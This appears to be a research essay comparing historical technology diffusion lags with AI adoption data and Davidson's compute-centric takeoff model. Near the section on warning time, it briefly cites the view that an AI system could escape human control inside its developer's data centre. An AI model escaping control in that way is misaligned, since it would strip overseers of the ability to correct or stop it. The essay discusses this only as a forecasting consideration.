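| Pearl Street station, 1882 | 27 | 37 | 47 |
| First motor in a factory, probably 1883 | 26 | 36 | 46 |
| Niagara Falls, 1894 | 15 | 25 | 35 |

The lag for electricity can therefore be anything from 15 to 50 years. Measuring adoption in homes gives other figures. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that nearly 70% of American households had electricity by 1929, 47 years after Pearl Street. In the 1940 census, 78.7% of homes had electric light, which makes the lag 58 years at that threshold.

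I think 1894 is a better starting point than 1882 for a comparison with broadly useful AI. In 1882 the Pearl Street station served only nearby customers, and motors usually produced less than one horsepower, so most kinds of business had little use for them. By the mid-1890s alternating current could carry power over long distances, and several kinds of factories were using it profitably. Starting in 1894 shortens the famous forty-year lag to 25 years.

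### Steam was slower

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that the engine took about 80 years to give British productivity a major boost. In Britain, steam supplied only as much power as water in 1830, and almost half of steam power was still used in mining and cotton in 1870. In America, water supplied more power than steam until 1870, according to *Electrical Systems in Retrospect and Prospect*.

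Crafts used growth accounting, which estimates how much of the growth in output per worker came from a particular technology. One part of the calculation takes the growth in the number of the technology's machines per worker and multiplies it by the share of national income those machines earn. Another part adds the gains from making the technology more efficient.

The first part explains much of the delay. Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.1% of national income, so the extra engines added about 0.004 percentage points to annual growth (0.1% × 4.3%). Between 1850 and 1870, horsepower per worker grew only slightly faster, by 5.2% a year, but the engines' share of income had reached 1.2%, so the extra engines added 0.06 points. A technology can grow quickly for decades and still add little to overall growth because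 there is so little of it at first.

Better engines and railways raised steam's contribution further:

| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in British output per worker, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam power was also slow to get cheaper. Watt's engine used low-pressure steam, and a horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill as much per year in 1830 as in 1800. High-pressure engines needed less than half as much coal, but they required better boilers, which arrived in the 1840s, and a theory of heat that explained why high pressure helped. By 1870 the annual cost of a horsepower had fallen by about 60%. Factory owners who kept using water power until then were often right to do so.

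The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), says that steam had its peak impact about a hundred years after Watt. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 80 years, which runs to the first large effect rather than the peak. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine of 1712, which miners used long before Watt improved on it, would add 57 years to either figure.

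The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as a separate technology, as railways show. They ran on steam, so they could count as a late stage of Watt's invention. If they are treated as a separate technology, the lag starts in 1830, when the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. Railways already contributed 0.16 percentage points a year to growth over the next two decades, and 0.26 in 1850–1870. Their greatest effect therefore came 20 to 40 years after the line opened, even though they needed thousands of miles of track.

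### Computers were faster, at least by one measure

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as the Solow paradox. David and Wright note that in 1979 computers and other office machines supplied no more than 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. By 1990 the share was 13.8%. When economists started to worry about the missing productivity gains, computers were about as widespread as electricity had been in factories at the start of the twentieth century.

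The productivity gains from computers arrived in the late 1990s. American output per hour grew by 1.54% a year in 1991–1995 and by 2.43% in 1996–2001, according to estimates Crafts adapted from Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The contribution of information and communications technology rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, which accounts for the whole acceleration. The lag was 25 years if counted from Intel's 4004 chip in 1971, or 45 years if counted from 1951, when the US Census Bureau received one of the first commercial computers.

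In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts doubts that there was ever much of a paradox. Information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in 1974–1990, when people complained that computers did nothing for productivity, while steam added 0.38 at its peak. Crafts thinks a little under 0.2 points of the computer figure comes from the way American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality, but computers would still be ahead without it. Crafts concludes that the true puzzle is why economists had expected a larger effect sooner.

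Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote a few months before Crafts's 2003 paper that, to some extent, everyone still seemed to be waiting for computers to show up in the productivity figures. They looked at growth in the whole economy, while Crafts looked at the part that came from computers. A technology can contribute a good deal to growth while total growth remains disappointing, if the rest of the economy is doing badly. Growth accounting also can't measure how fast the economy would have grown without computers, since businesses would have spent the money on something else.

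### What 166 countries add

To get beyond a few famous examples, economists have measured many technologies at once. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after invention. The published version, from 2010, gives 45 years. Later work with more technologies and 139 countries found similar averages of 42 years in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) and 41 years in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026).

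These numbers are close to David's forty years only by coincidence. In this research, "adoption" means roughly when a country *starts* to use a technology, not when half its factories use it. Comin and Hobijn estimate that date from the shape of the growth in use, which tends to be steep at first and flatter later. If growth is flattening faster in one country than in another, the first country probably started more recently, other things being equal.

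For steam and motor ships, whose invention is dated to 1788, the method gives a start of adoption in 1813 in the United States (a lag of 25 years), 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria (a lag of 171 years). The 45-year average therefore depends heavily on how long technologies took to reach poorer countries, and it overestimates the lag in the leading economies. Lags also vary widely. In the 2008 version, the median was 35 years and the standard deviation was 39, and only about two thirds of the country-technology pairs produced usable estimates.

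Newer technologies seem to reach countries sooner. Comin and Hobijn found that the average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers and postwar globalisation did not start it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that lagging countries caught up three times as quickly with technologies developed since 1925 as with older ones.

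Fink and colleagues brought the data closer to the present. Their average lag is 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and only 2 for 4G mobile networks.

I would not put much weight on the last of those. Their 4G data end in 2023, and 4G launched commercially in 2009, so no country in the data could have taken longer than 14 years. Slow adopters of very new technologies are therefore missing. They also measure 4G's lag from its commercial launch, but solar power's from a 1954 laboratory cell (an average of 56 years) and electric cars' from a 1973 General Motors prototype (an average of 37 years). Some of the apparent acceleration comes from measuring the newest technologies from a later stage of development.

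Projecting the trend forward also gives odd results, and Comin and Hobijn themselves say that it can't continue forever. Their equations imply that a technology invented in 2022 would take about ten years to reach advanced economies and eight to reach developing ones, but nothing in the history of technology suggests that rich countries will be last.

Starting sooner also doesn't mean businesses will use a technology heavily sooner. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that computers spread through American industry more slowly than electricity had. Adoption of electricity stopped accelerating by about 1905, 11 years after the start date they chose for it, while adoption of computers kept accelerating until about 1997, 26 years after its start date. Yet in their data, computer prices fell by a factof about 10,000, compared with a factor of ten for electricity. They suggest the falling price may have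 been a reason to wait, because a business that waited could buy a much better machine for the same money.

The main lags are together here, each with its start and end.

| Technology and place | From | To | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | As much power as water, 1830 | 61 |
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | First major boost to productivity | About 80 |
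| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Peak contribution to growth | About 100 |
| Railways, Britain | First major line, 1830 | Peak contribution to growth, 1850–1870 | 20–40 |
| Electricity, US factories | Pearl Street, 1882 | Half of factory power and start of the productivity surge, 1919 | 37 |
| Electricity, US factories | Niagara Falls, 1894 | Same | 25 |
| Computers, US | Intel's 4004 chip, 1971 | Faster productivity growth, 1996 | 25 |
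| 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | A country starts to use it | 45 on average |
| Personal computers, 63 countries | Invention, 1973 | A country starts to use it | 14 on average |
| Internet, 43 countries | Invention, 1983 | A country starts to use it | 6 on average |

### How much three cases can tell us

Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, and they are not fully independent, since factories replaced steam with electricity and computers run on it. Productivity lags of about 80, 37 and 25 years would be weak evidence that the next will be shorter still, because the downward trend depends on which starting points are chosen, and other choices are also reasonable. Measuring electricity's lag from Niagara Falls instead of Pearl Street makes it as short as that of computers, and measuring the computer lag from 1951 makes it longer than electricity's.

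There is no agreed list of general-purpose technologies to draw more cases from. David and Wright describe one proposed list that includes waterwheels, railways, motor vehicles, lasers, the internet and even the factory system. They say history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

Such lists include only inventions that eventually mattered and leave out promising ones that failed, which makes success look more certain than it was. But the usual examples are probably slower than a fair sample would be. David chose electricity because he wanted to explain a delay, and technologies with immediate benefits rarely become the subject of famous papers. The start dates are also chosen in hindsight. Few people in 1971 would have picked a chip designed for a desk calculator as the beginning of an era.

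The comparison between electricity and computers has already had one test. Jovanovic and Rousseau listed more differences between the two eras than similarities. Computers got cheaper much faster and led to more patents, while electricity spread more evenly across industries. They still thought the eras were similar enough to predict that growth in the first half of this century would be higher than in the 1950s and 1960s. Half of that period has passed, and the prediction looks poor. American productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s and has been well below its postwar rate for most of the time since. David's comparison correctly suggested that a surge might still be coming, but the computer surge was much shorter than people expected.

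David and Wright had warned against that kind of forecast in 1999. They thought electricity's history was a good reason not to be disappointed in computers yet, but not a reason to expect that a productivity surge must come, still less that computers would follow the same curve. The same caution applies to claims that AI will repeat electricity's path. Twenty years of poor productivity figures are consistent with either a coming boom like that of the 1920s or no boom at all.

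### From first use to a stronger successor

These lags run from a technology's first use to its effect on an economy, so even a much larger collection of them would not measure the gap between broadly useful AI and a far more capable successor. For example, the slowness of factories to rebuild around electric motors is almost no evidence of how quickly anyone could have invented a better motor.

Steam is the closest match, because much of its delay came from the machine itself. Watt's engine was useful, but high-pressure engines made steam cheap enough for general use, and they did not become economical in textile mills until about the 1840s. The gap between a useful engine and a much better one was some 70 or 80 years. But this is a single example from a time when, as Crafts says, science and technology were relatively primitive. The better engine also mainly provided the same kind of power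 at a lower price.

How useful the base rate is therefore depends on what marks the end of the gap. The time mill owners took to scrap their shafts is nearly irrelevant if the gap ends when a lab has a superhuman AI researcher. The history matters much more if the gap lasts until world output doubles in a year, because people or machines would first have to build and reorganise a great deal. Even then, part of the delay might start only when the stronger AI arrives.

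If AI like today's spread as electricity did, it might produce a productivity surge 25 to 37 years after the release of ChatGPT, between 2047 and 2059. A much more powerful system could still arrive in 2028, because this estimate covers only AI like today's.

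## Judging whether AI will spread at the old pace

We can use electricity's history to date an AI productivity surge only if AI spreads about as fast as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the view that AI will spread at roughly the old pace, call their position "AI as normal technology". In their sense, a "normal" technology can still have major effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and expected its economic effects to unfold over a couple of decades. That points to about 2046, just before the 2047 to 2059 range implied by electricity's lag.

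### Why the effects could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay divides the path from research to economic change into four stages, each moving at its own speed. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, which have the same title, also cover what slows each stage down and how to measure it.

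| Stage | What happens | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods, such as large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products, such as an AI code editor | Models are capable but unreliable | Trials of how much a product helps people with real work |
| Adoption | People and firms start to use the products | Learning and safety concerns | Surveys |
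| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to make full use of them | Reorganisation and politics | Economic indicators |

A lab breakthrough directly speeds up only the first stage. The last stage is the slowest, and Narayanan said in July that it had hardly begun.

Safety can slow the middle stages even when the method works. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but this practice took over two decades because developers could not safely put early versions on every road to collect data. In medicine, clinical trials often require thousands of people and 10–15 years, so a drug that AI designed in an afternoon could still need years of testing.

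Reliability is a separate problem from capability. Suppose an AI agent gets 70% of tasks right. If it always succeeds on the same 70%, a company can give it only those tasks. If it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. For now, Narayanan argues, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and working without supervision.

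Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. Even if AI reduced coding time to zero, the other two thirds would take as long as before, so an engineer could finish at most 50% more projects. To gain more than that, a company would have to change how it does the rest of the work.

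*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) is the newest statement of the view, in which they also announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will still determine how fast AI spreads. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor had already told readers that neither a disappointing model nor a surprising breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. That is consistent, but it means that four years of rapid progress in AI models can't count as evidence against the thesis. They make one exception, saying that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build their own better successors.

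### Why AI could spread faster

Much of the delay in adopting electricity came from having to build power stations, install wiring and put up new buildings first. AI reaches people through phones, computers and networks they already have. The companies that run it had to build data centres, but a better model can reach all their customers on the day of its release.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has probably made AI spread slightly faster, but they argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because having access to a tool is different from using it well. Their best example is that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

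What happened next supports the view that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies did. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose a model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything, because OpenAI had made the choice for them. An electricity company, by contrast, couldn't rearrange a customer's mill by changing a setting at the power station.

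Adopting AI also avoids some of the cost of abandoning old equipment, which David and Wright blamed for most of electricity's delay. A mill owner had to write off a building, whereas a firm can pay for AI by the month and cancel. Firms do have old software and procedures that they would rather not replace, but AI may be able to help with its own installation. For example, a coding agent can write the program that connects a model to a company's records. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the 2025 essay, suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to adapt jobs to earlier technologies. How much this helps depends on the obstacle. Narayanan's list includes unreliability, old computer systems, professional knowledge that nobody has written down, and regulation. Coding agents can help a good deal with old computer systems, but they can't remove regulation. In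 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as John Deere, the tractor maker, to get its models working.

The biggest difference would be AI that can take over a worker's job as it stands, using the same email, forms and software. In most offices wages are by far the largest cost, so an AI system that could do a clerk's whole job would save a lot of money before anyone redesigned anything. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that factories gained little from simply swapping a steam engine for a motor, but energy was such a small part of a factory's costs that even free power would have saved its owner very little.

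Whether such a system is coming is a question about capability. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the entire dispute comes down to that question, and argues that developers can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and then train AI on the recordings. Reducing the dispute to capability goes a little too far, because some obstacles would remain even for a perfect worker; a flawless AI doctor, for example, would still need permission to prescribe.

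AI can also spread without every existing firm changing, because new firms can organise themselves around it from the start and take customers from the old ones. Some will break rules to do it, as Uber did with taxi laws. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger and more productive firms, which fits this account, but the finding could also mean that young firms try new software sooner.

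### What the Census Bureau counts

The best long-running figures on business use of AI in the United States come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau has a panel of 1.2 million businesses and sends questions to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business is surveyed about once every twelve weeks.

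The Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements could now say yes. The share immediately jumped to more than 17%. Because the jump came from the new question, a chart that joins the two series shows a surge in adoption that didn't occur.

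On the broader question, AI use rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then had to change the wording again because an executive order had renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

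That is a rise of 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks. If it continued at that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by about November 2029, seven years after the release of ChatGPT. Electric motors took 37 years from the opening of Pearl Street to supply half of factory power. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because a firm counts as an AI user if one employee used AI once in two weeks. A fair equivalent for electricity would be the share of factories with at least one electric light.

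AI use also varies widely around the average, by firm size and sector. Willison's figures, averaged over six surveys to reduce noise, put use at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine. In May, AI use was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

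Firms have become good at predicting their own AI use, at least a few months ahead. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months with the share that later did. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Two years earlier, firms had expected AI use to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%.

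### Why other surveys give higher figures

Other measures of AI adoption range from about two fifths to nearly nine tenths. They mostly disagree because they count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | What qualifies as use | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms, large and small counted equally | Any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers | Generative AI for their job | 40.5%, third quarter of 2026 |
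| Ramp | US businesses that pay through Ramp | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69%, published February 2026 |
| Atlanta Fed | US workforce, by employer | An executive says the firm has adopted AI | 78%, end of 2025 |
| McKinsey | Respondents in 97 countries | Their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly nine in ten, May–June 2026 |

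At the end of 2025, AI adoption was about 18% by the Census Bureau's measure, about 41% by the worker survey's and about 78% by the Atlanta Fed's. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, explains that the Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 employees, while the Atlanta Fed gives the bank more weight. If, for example, one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each don't, then 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the employees work for a firm that does.

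Firm size explains less of the real difference than this example suggests. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the share rose from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the Atlanta Fed's. The rest must come from other differences, such as who answers and how much use they think is worth mentioning. Executives may also want their firm to sound modern. Workers can use AI when their firm has not adopted it, which would help explain why the worker survey gives a higher figure than the Census Bureau does even after weighting.

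Ramp sells company cards and expense software, so it can see what its customers buy without relying on them to report it accurately. But the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the data miss free tools and AI features inside other software. They also cover only Ramp's customers, which are unlikely to be typical businesses, so the Fed's summary that "more than half of all businesses" pay for AI is too strong. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, adds that a company might pay for subscriptions its staff rarely open. McKinsey's sample leans towards big organisations, with 36% of respondents working at ones with revenue above $1 billion.

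Because the levels depend so much on survey design, following one survey over time is safer, though a few months of data can still mislead. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of Census data seemed to show AI use falling at large firms, but on the broader question those firms' use rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. In the worker survey, AI use rose to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 40.5% in the third. Brown has found no explanation for the drop, and one quarter is too little to show that workers are losing interest.

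### Comparing AI with PCs and the internet

Generative AI gained users faster than the personal computer did. About 40% of American adults had used it within two years of its first mass-market product, compared with 20% for PCs within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that PCs were expensive, while many AI tools are free. They also think AI might be spreading more slowly than PCs did, measured by hours of use. In August 2024, when the 40% figure made headlines, generative AI took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

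*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, calls these "somewhat twisted choices of relative measure". The criticism is partly fair. Counting users overstates AI's spread because AI is so easy to try, but showing that PCs spread faster when measured by hours of use would require figures for how long people used them in the early 1980s.

The internet is an awkward comparison for the same reason. In the 1990s people had to buy a computer and pay for a slow connection to a network with few websites. They gradually learned what it was good for as prices fell and more went online. With AI, people had access before they had learned to use it well. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's account it had only about 200 million a year later, once the curious had tried it. Narayanan expects AI to end up like the internet, which took a few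 decades to become part of most office work and, in his view, had only small effects on productivity.

Measures of heavy use are all still low. In Yotzov and colleagues' data, executives reported 1.5 hours of AI use a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. Brown cites research on workers which found that fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. Firms in the Census data mostly use AI for three or fewer kinds of task.

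To compare AI with electricity's share of factory power, the share of working hours that involve AI is a better measure than the share of firms that use it. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899, 17 years after the Pearl Street power station opened. AI has reached a few per cent of working hours in two to four years, which would make its spread several times faster, but electricity had done almost nothing for productivity at that level. The comparison is rough, and hours of use are becoming a worse measure as agents improve. An agent that works alone all night does more than a chatbot consulted for an hour, but it may take only a minute of a person's time.

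### Evidence that would separate the two views

The amount of work AI does without supervision is a better test of the two views than the Census survey's share of firms using AI, which both sides expect to keep rising. Second Thoughts singles out human oversight as something to watch, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. Brown quotes a Wharton survey in which two thirds of departments said they used AI agents, but only 17% let an agent finish a task without a person approving each step. If that 17% rose to 60% within two years and firms kept their other procedures, AI would be taking over work without the long reorganisation that factories needed. If it stayed near 17% while the models got much better, Narayanan's explanation would look right.

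We can also check whether adoption speeds up after a jump in ability, such as the one in coding agents in late 2025. In the Census survey, AI use rose by 1.6 points in the 16 weeks to 8 March 2026 and by 5.7 points in the next 30 weeks, so the weekly pace almost doubled. In Ramp's data, growth in the number of businesses paying Anthropic, which makes one of the leading coding agents, sped up sharply in early 2026. The timing suggests that better models bring in users within months. But the Census figure can move by more than a point between surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept all of this, because their argument rests mainly on the stage after adoption.

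Evidence about that last stage is scarcer, but comparing industries would help. If AI transforms lightly regulated work such as marketing while medicine and law hardly change, regulation is the main obstacle, and better models won't remove it. If marketing departments also look much the same in 2029, the delay comes from habit and organisation. It would suggest faster spread than in the past if each new generation of AI took less time to install than the last, or if new firms with very few employees started winning customers from large ones.

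On present evidence, AI is reaching users much faster than electricity did, but firms are not yet reorganising around it unusually quickly. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks society resists change more than it did in earlier revolutions. A forecaster who assumes AI will take as long to spread as electricity did will probably predict first use too late, and has little evidence yet about the stages that follow.

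### More time or less warning

Whether a long adoption lag helps people who want time to adapt depends on how fast AI itself is improving.

Suppose a useful AI system exists today, a transformative one will exist in G years, and any system takes L years to visibly affect the economy. The useful system's effects appear in economic statistics after L years, which leaves G − L years of warning before the transformative system exists. The transformative system's own effects appear after G + L years. A larger L therefore shortens the warning and delays the transformative system's effects.

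| Years until transformative system (G) | Lag (L) | Warning from statistics (G − L) | Years until its economic effects (G + L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | None; the signal comes 2 years late | 8 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

If G is three years, raising the lag from one year to five gives workers and tax authorities four more years to prepare for the economic effects, but it also removes all the warning that statistics could have given. This calculation assumes the same lag for all systems. A stronger system might spread faster than a weaker one, which would reduce the extra time to prepare without restoring the warning.

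Which column matters depends on whether AI has to spread before it can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and on that view a slow spread gives society time to respond to both. Christiano thinks a system could escape human control while still in the data centre where its developers trained it. In that case slow adoption elsewhere would not protect anyone, and the economy would look ordinary in the meantime.

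Slow adoption could also slow AI development. The 2025 essay argues that AI must increasingly learn from use in the real world, as self-driving cars did. If so, a longer lag would also increase G and restore some of the lost warning. But Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while institutions change slowly. That would mean a small G and a large L, the combination in which economic statistics give the least warning. They plan to test directly how well AI can do open-ended AI research, so that warnings can come before the economy changes.

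## Estimating the remaining distance with a compute model

How much warning we can get from the economy depends on how many years separate useful AI from transformative AI. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) was the first full attempt to calculate that number. Davidson counts the years from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive work, measured by 2020 pay, to when it could take over all of it. His median estimate was three years.

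He calls 20% a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might pass 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already be close to transforming the world. About half of the roughly $100 trillion world economy pays for human labour, so at 20%, AI could add about 20% of $50 trillion, or $10 trillion a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

### Distance divided by speed

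In Davidson's model, the length of the gap is roughly a distance divided by an average speed. The distance is how much more effective compute a developer needs to train AI that can do every cognitive task than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling. It is the product of three quantities:

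effective compute = money spent on computation × computation per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

The speed is how fast effective compute is growing for the world's largest training runs. Effective compute increases when companies spend more, chips improve or researchers find better algorithms.

Davidson's best guess for the distance is 10,000 times, or four factors of ten (10 × 10 × 10 × 10). He first estimated the speed as if AI gave no help with research. Effective compute would grow about fivefold a year while companies devoted a rising share of the world's chips to a single training run, then about 2.5-fold a year once that share could rise no further. The average is about 3.2-fold a year, or half a factor of ten, so four factors of ten take eight years. In general:

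years = log₁₀(distance) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Distance | Years at 3.2-fold yearly growth | Years at 5-fold | Years at 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times (two factors of ten) | 4 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 10,000 times (four) | 8 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 100 million times (eight) | 16 | 11.4 | 4 |

The faster columns matter because Davidson expects AI to help. In a post about the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he wrote that effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during the gap and could grow a hundredfold. Growth could also be faster over a short distance, because a company could cover most of it just by using more of the world's chips. For that reason, he expected two factors of ten to take two or three years, not four, even without help from AI.

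AI's contribution to research is small at first and then grows quickly. If AI automates half the tasks in AI research, researchers can spend all their time on the other half, which doubles their output there, and total output doubles if AI keeps pace. Running many more copies of the AI raises output further, but the human half increasingly limits the gain. Under Davidson's guess at the strength of that bottleneck, the total gain is at most eightfold. More generally, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. At 20% automation that is 1.25 to 1.95 times, and at 75% it is 4 to 64 times. These are short-term gains, and later discoveries become harder to make.

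The three-year median comes from adding such details one at a time. A fuller simulation without AI help gave about 12 years, because it included obstacles that the simple division leaves out. Letting AI do some of the research cut this to about five years. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible, and redrew any combination implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median distance to 3.3 factors of ten. The runs also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, and the median gap fell to 2.9 years.

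### The 2023 probabilities

Davidson's own probabilities, which assume full automation by 2100, differ a little from the simulation's. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a gap shorter than a year, in case AI improves in a sudden jump. He also generally lengthened the gap by about 30% to allow for delays such as collecting data and deploying new systems.

| From 20% to 100% in less than | All cognitive tasks in the economy | AI research tasks only |
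|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | Not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

He said that the numbers were still very much in flux, and that the one for three months was especially shaky.

Davidson thinks AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, even though the research column shows slower transitions. AI would therefore reach 20% of research tasks first, so the transition in research would start earlier. By the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already do 40% of those in AI research and be speeding up its own development.

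For example, suppose AI can do 20% of research tasks in 2030, 20% of all tasks in 2032, and 100% of both by 2035. Research takes five years to go from 20% to 100%, and the economy takes three. The last three years are the same in both counts, but the research count also includes two slow years at the beginning. A forecaster who sees AI doing a fifth of the work in an AI lab should therefore use the research column.

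Both columns also depend on how hard full automation is. Davidson's median guess was that full automation would take 10³⁶ computing operations with 2020 algorithms. If he lowered that to 10³¹, his probabilities for the whole economy would rise to 40% for less than a year, 70% for less than three years and 90% for less than ten. A lower requirement leaves less room for a long distance between 20% and 100% automation. The largest training run would also still use a small share of the world's chips when AI reached 20%, so companies could scale up quickly.

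### Where the 10,000 comes from

Nobody has measured the distance. Davidson put together several indirect clues, which point to anything from one factor of ten to eight.

He began with an upper limit. If full automation takes 10³⁶ operations, and an AI system trained with 10²⁷ would still fall short of 20% automation, the distance must be less than nine orders of magnitude. The 10²⁷ figure was his judgment about a model 300 times larger than the best of early 2023.

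Experience with language models suggested that the gap was about five orders of magnitude. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 300 times as much computation as GPT-2. After considering what each model could do, Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or 90,000 times as much computation (300 × 300). Projections of test scores also suggested that future models would master some language tests with about 10,000 times less computation than others. Jobs vary more than language tests do, so he thought the true distance might be larger.

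Comparisons between brains suggested a much shorter distance. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimps. A model three times larger, trained on three times as much data, needs about nine times the computation, or roughly one factor of ten. Another estimate used the finding that people with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. Davidson extrapolated this "heroically", in his word, to a brain ten times larger and got about 120 extra points. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the computation, or two factors of ten.

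Partly automating a job is difficult because its tasks depend on each other and firms need time to rearrange them. AI that can easily take over a fifth of a job may therefore be nearly able to take over all of it, which would shorten the remaining distance. But if some work requires training on tasks that last a month rather than ten seconds, each example takes about 260,000 times as long, and the distance could exceed five orders of magnitude of compute.

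The comparisons with brains are the weakest part. They put chimps, people and AI on a single scale of intelligence, although AI is already far better than people at some things and far worse at others. If AI can do the first 20% of tasks because they happen to suit it, the rest could be much harder. Davidson raises this objection himself, pointing out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of which was in farming, with machines that were nowhere near able to do the rest.

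The model is most sensitive to its least certain inputs. When Davidson varied each input in turn, the requirement for full automation affected the length of the gap most, and the distance came second. So the simulation can't make a guess about the distance more accurate, and is mainly useful for showing what follows from that guess.

Other objections concern effective compute itself. Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds applies, since a new method could make AI much more capable without a matching increase in computation. Davidson estimated about a 6% chance of a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The model also leaves out training data, and the gap could be longer if good data for complicated jobs takes years to collect.

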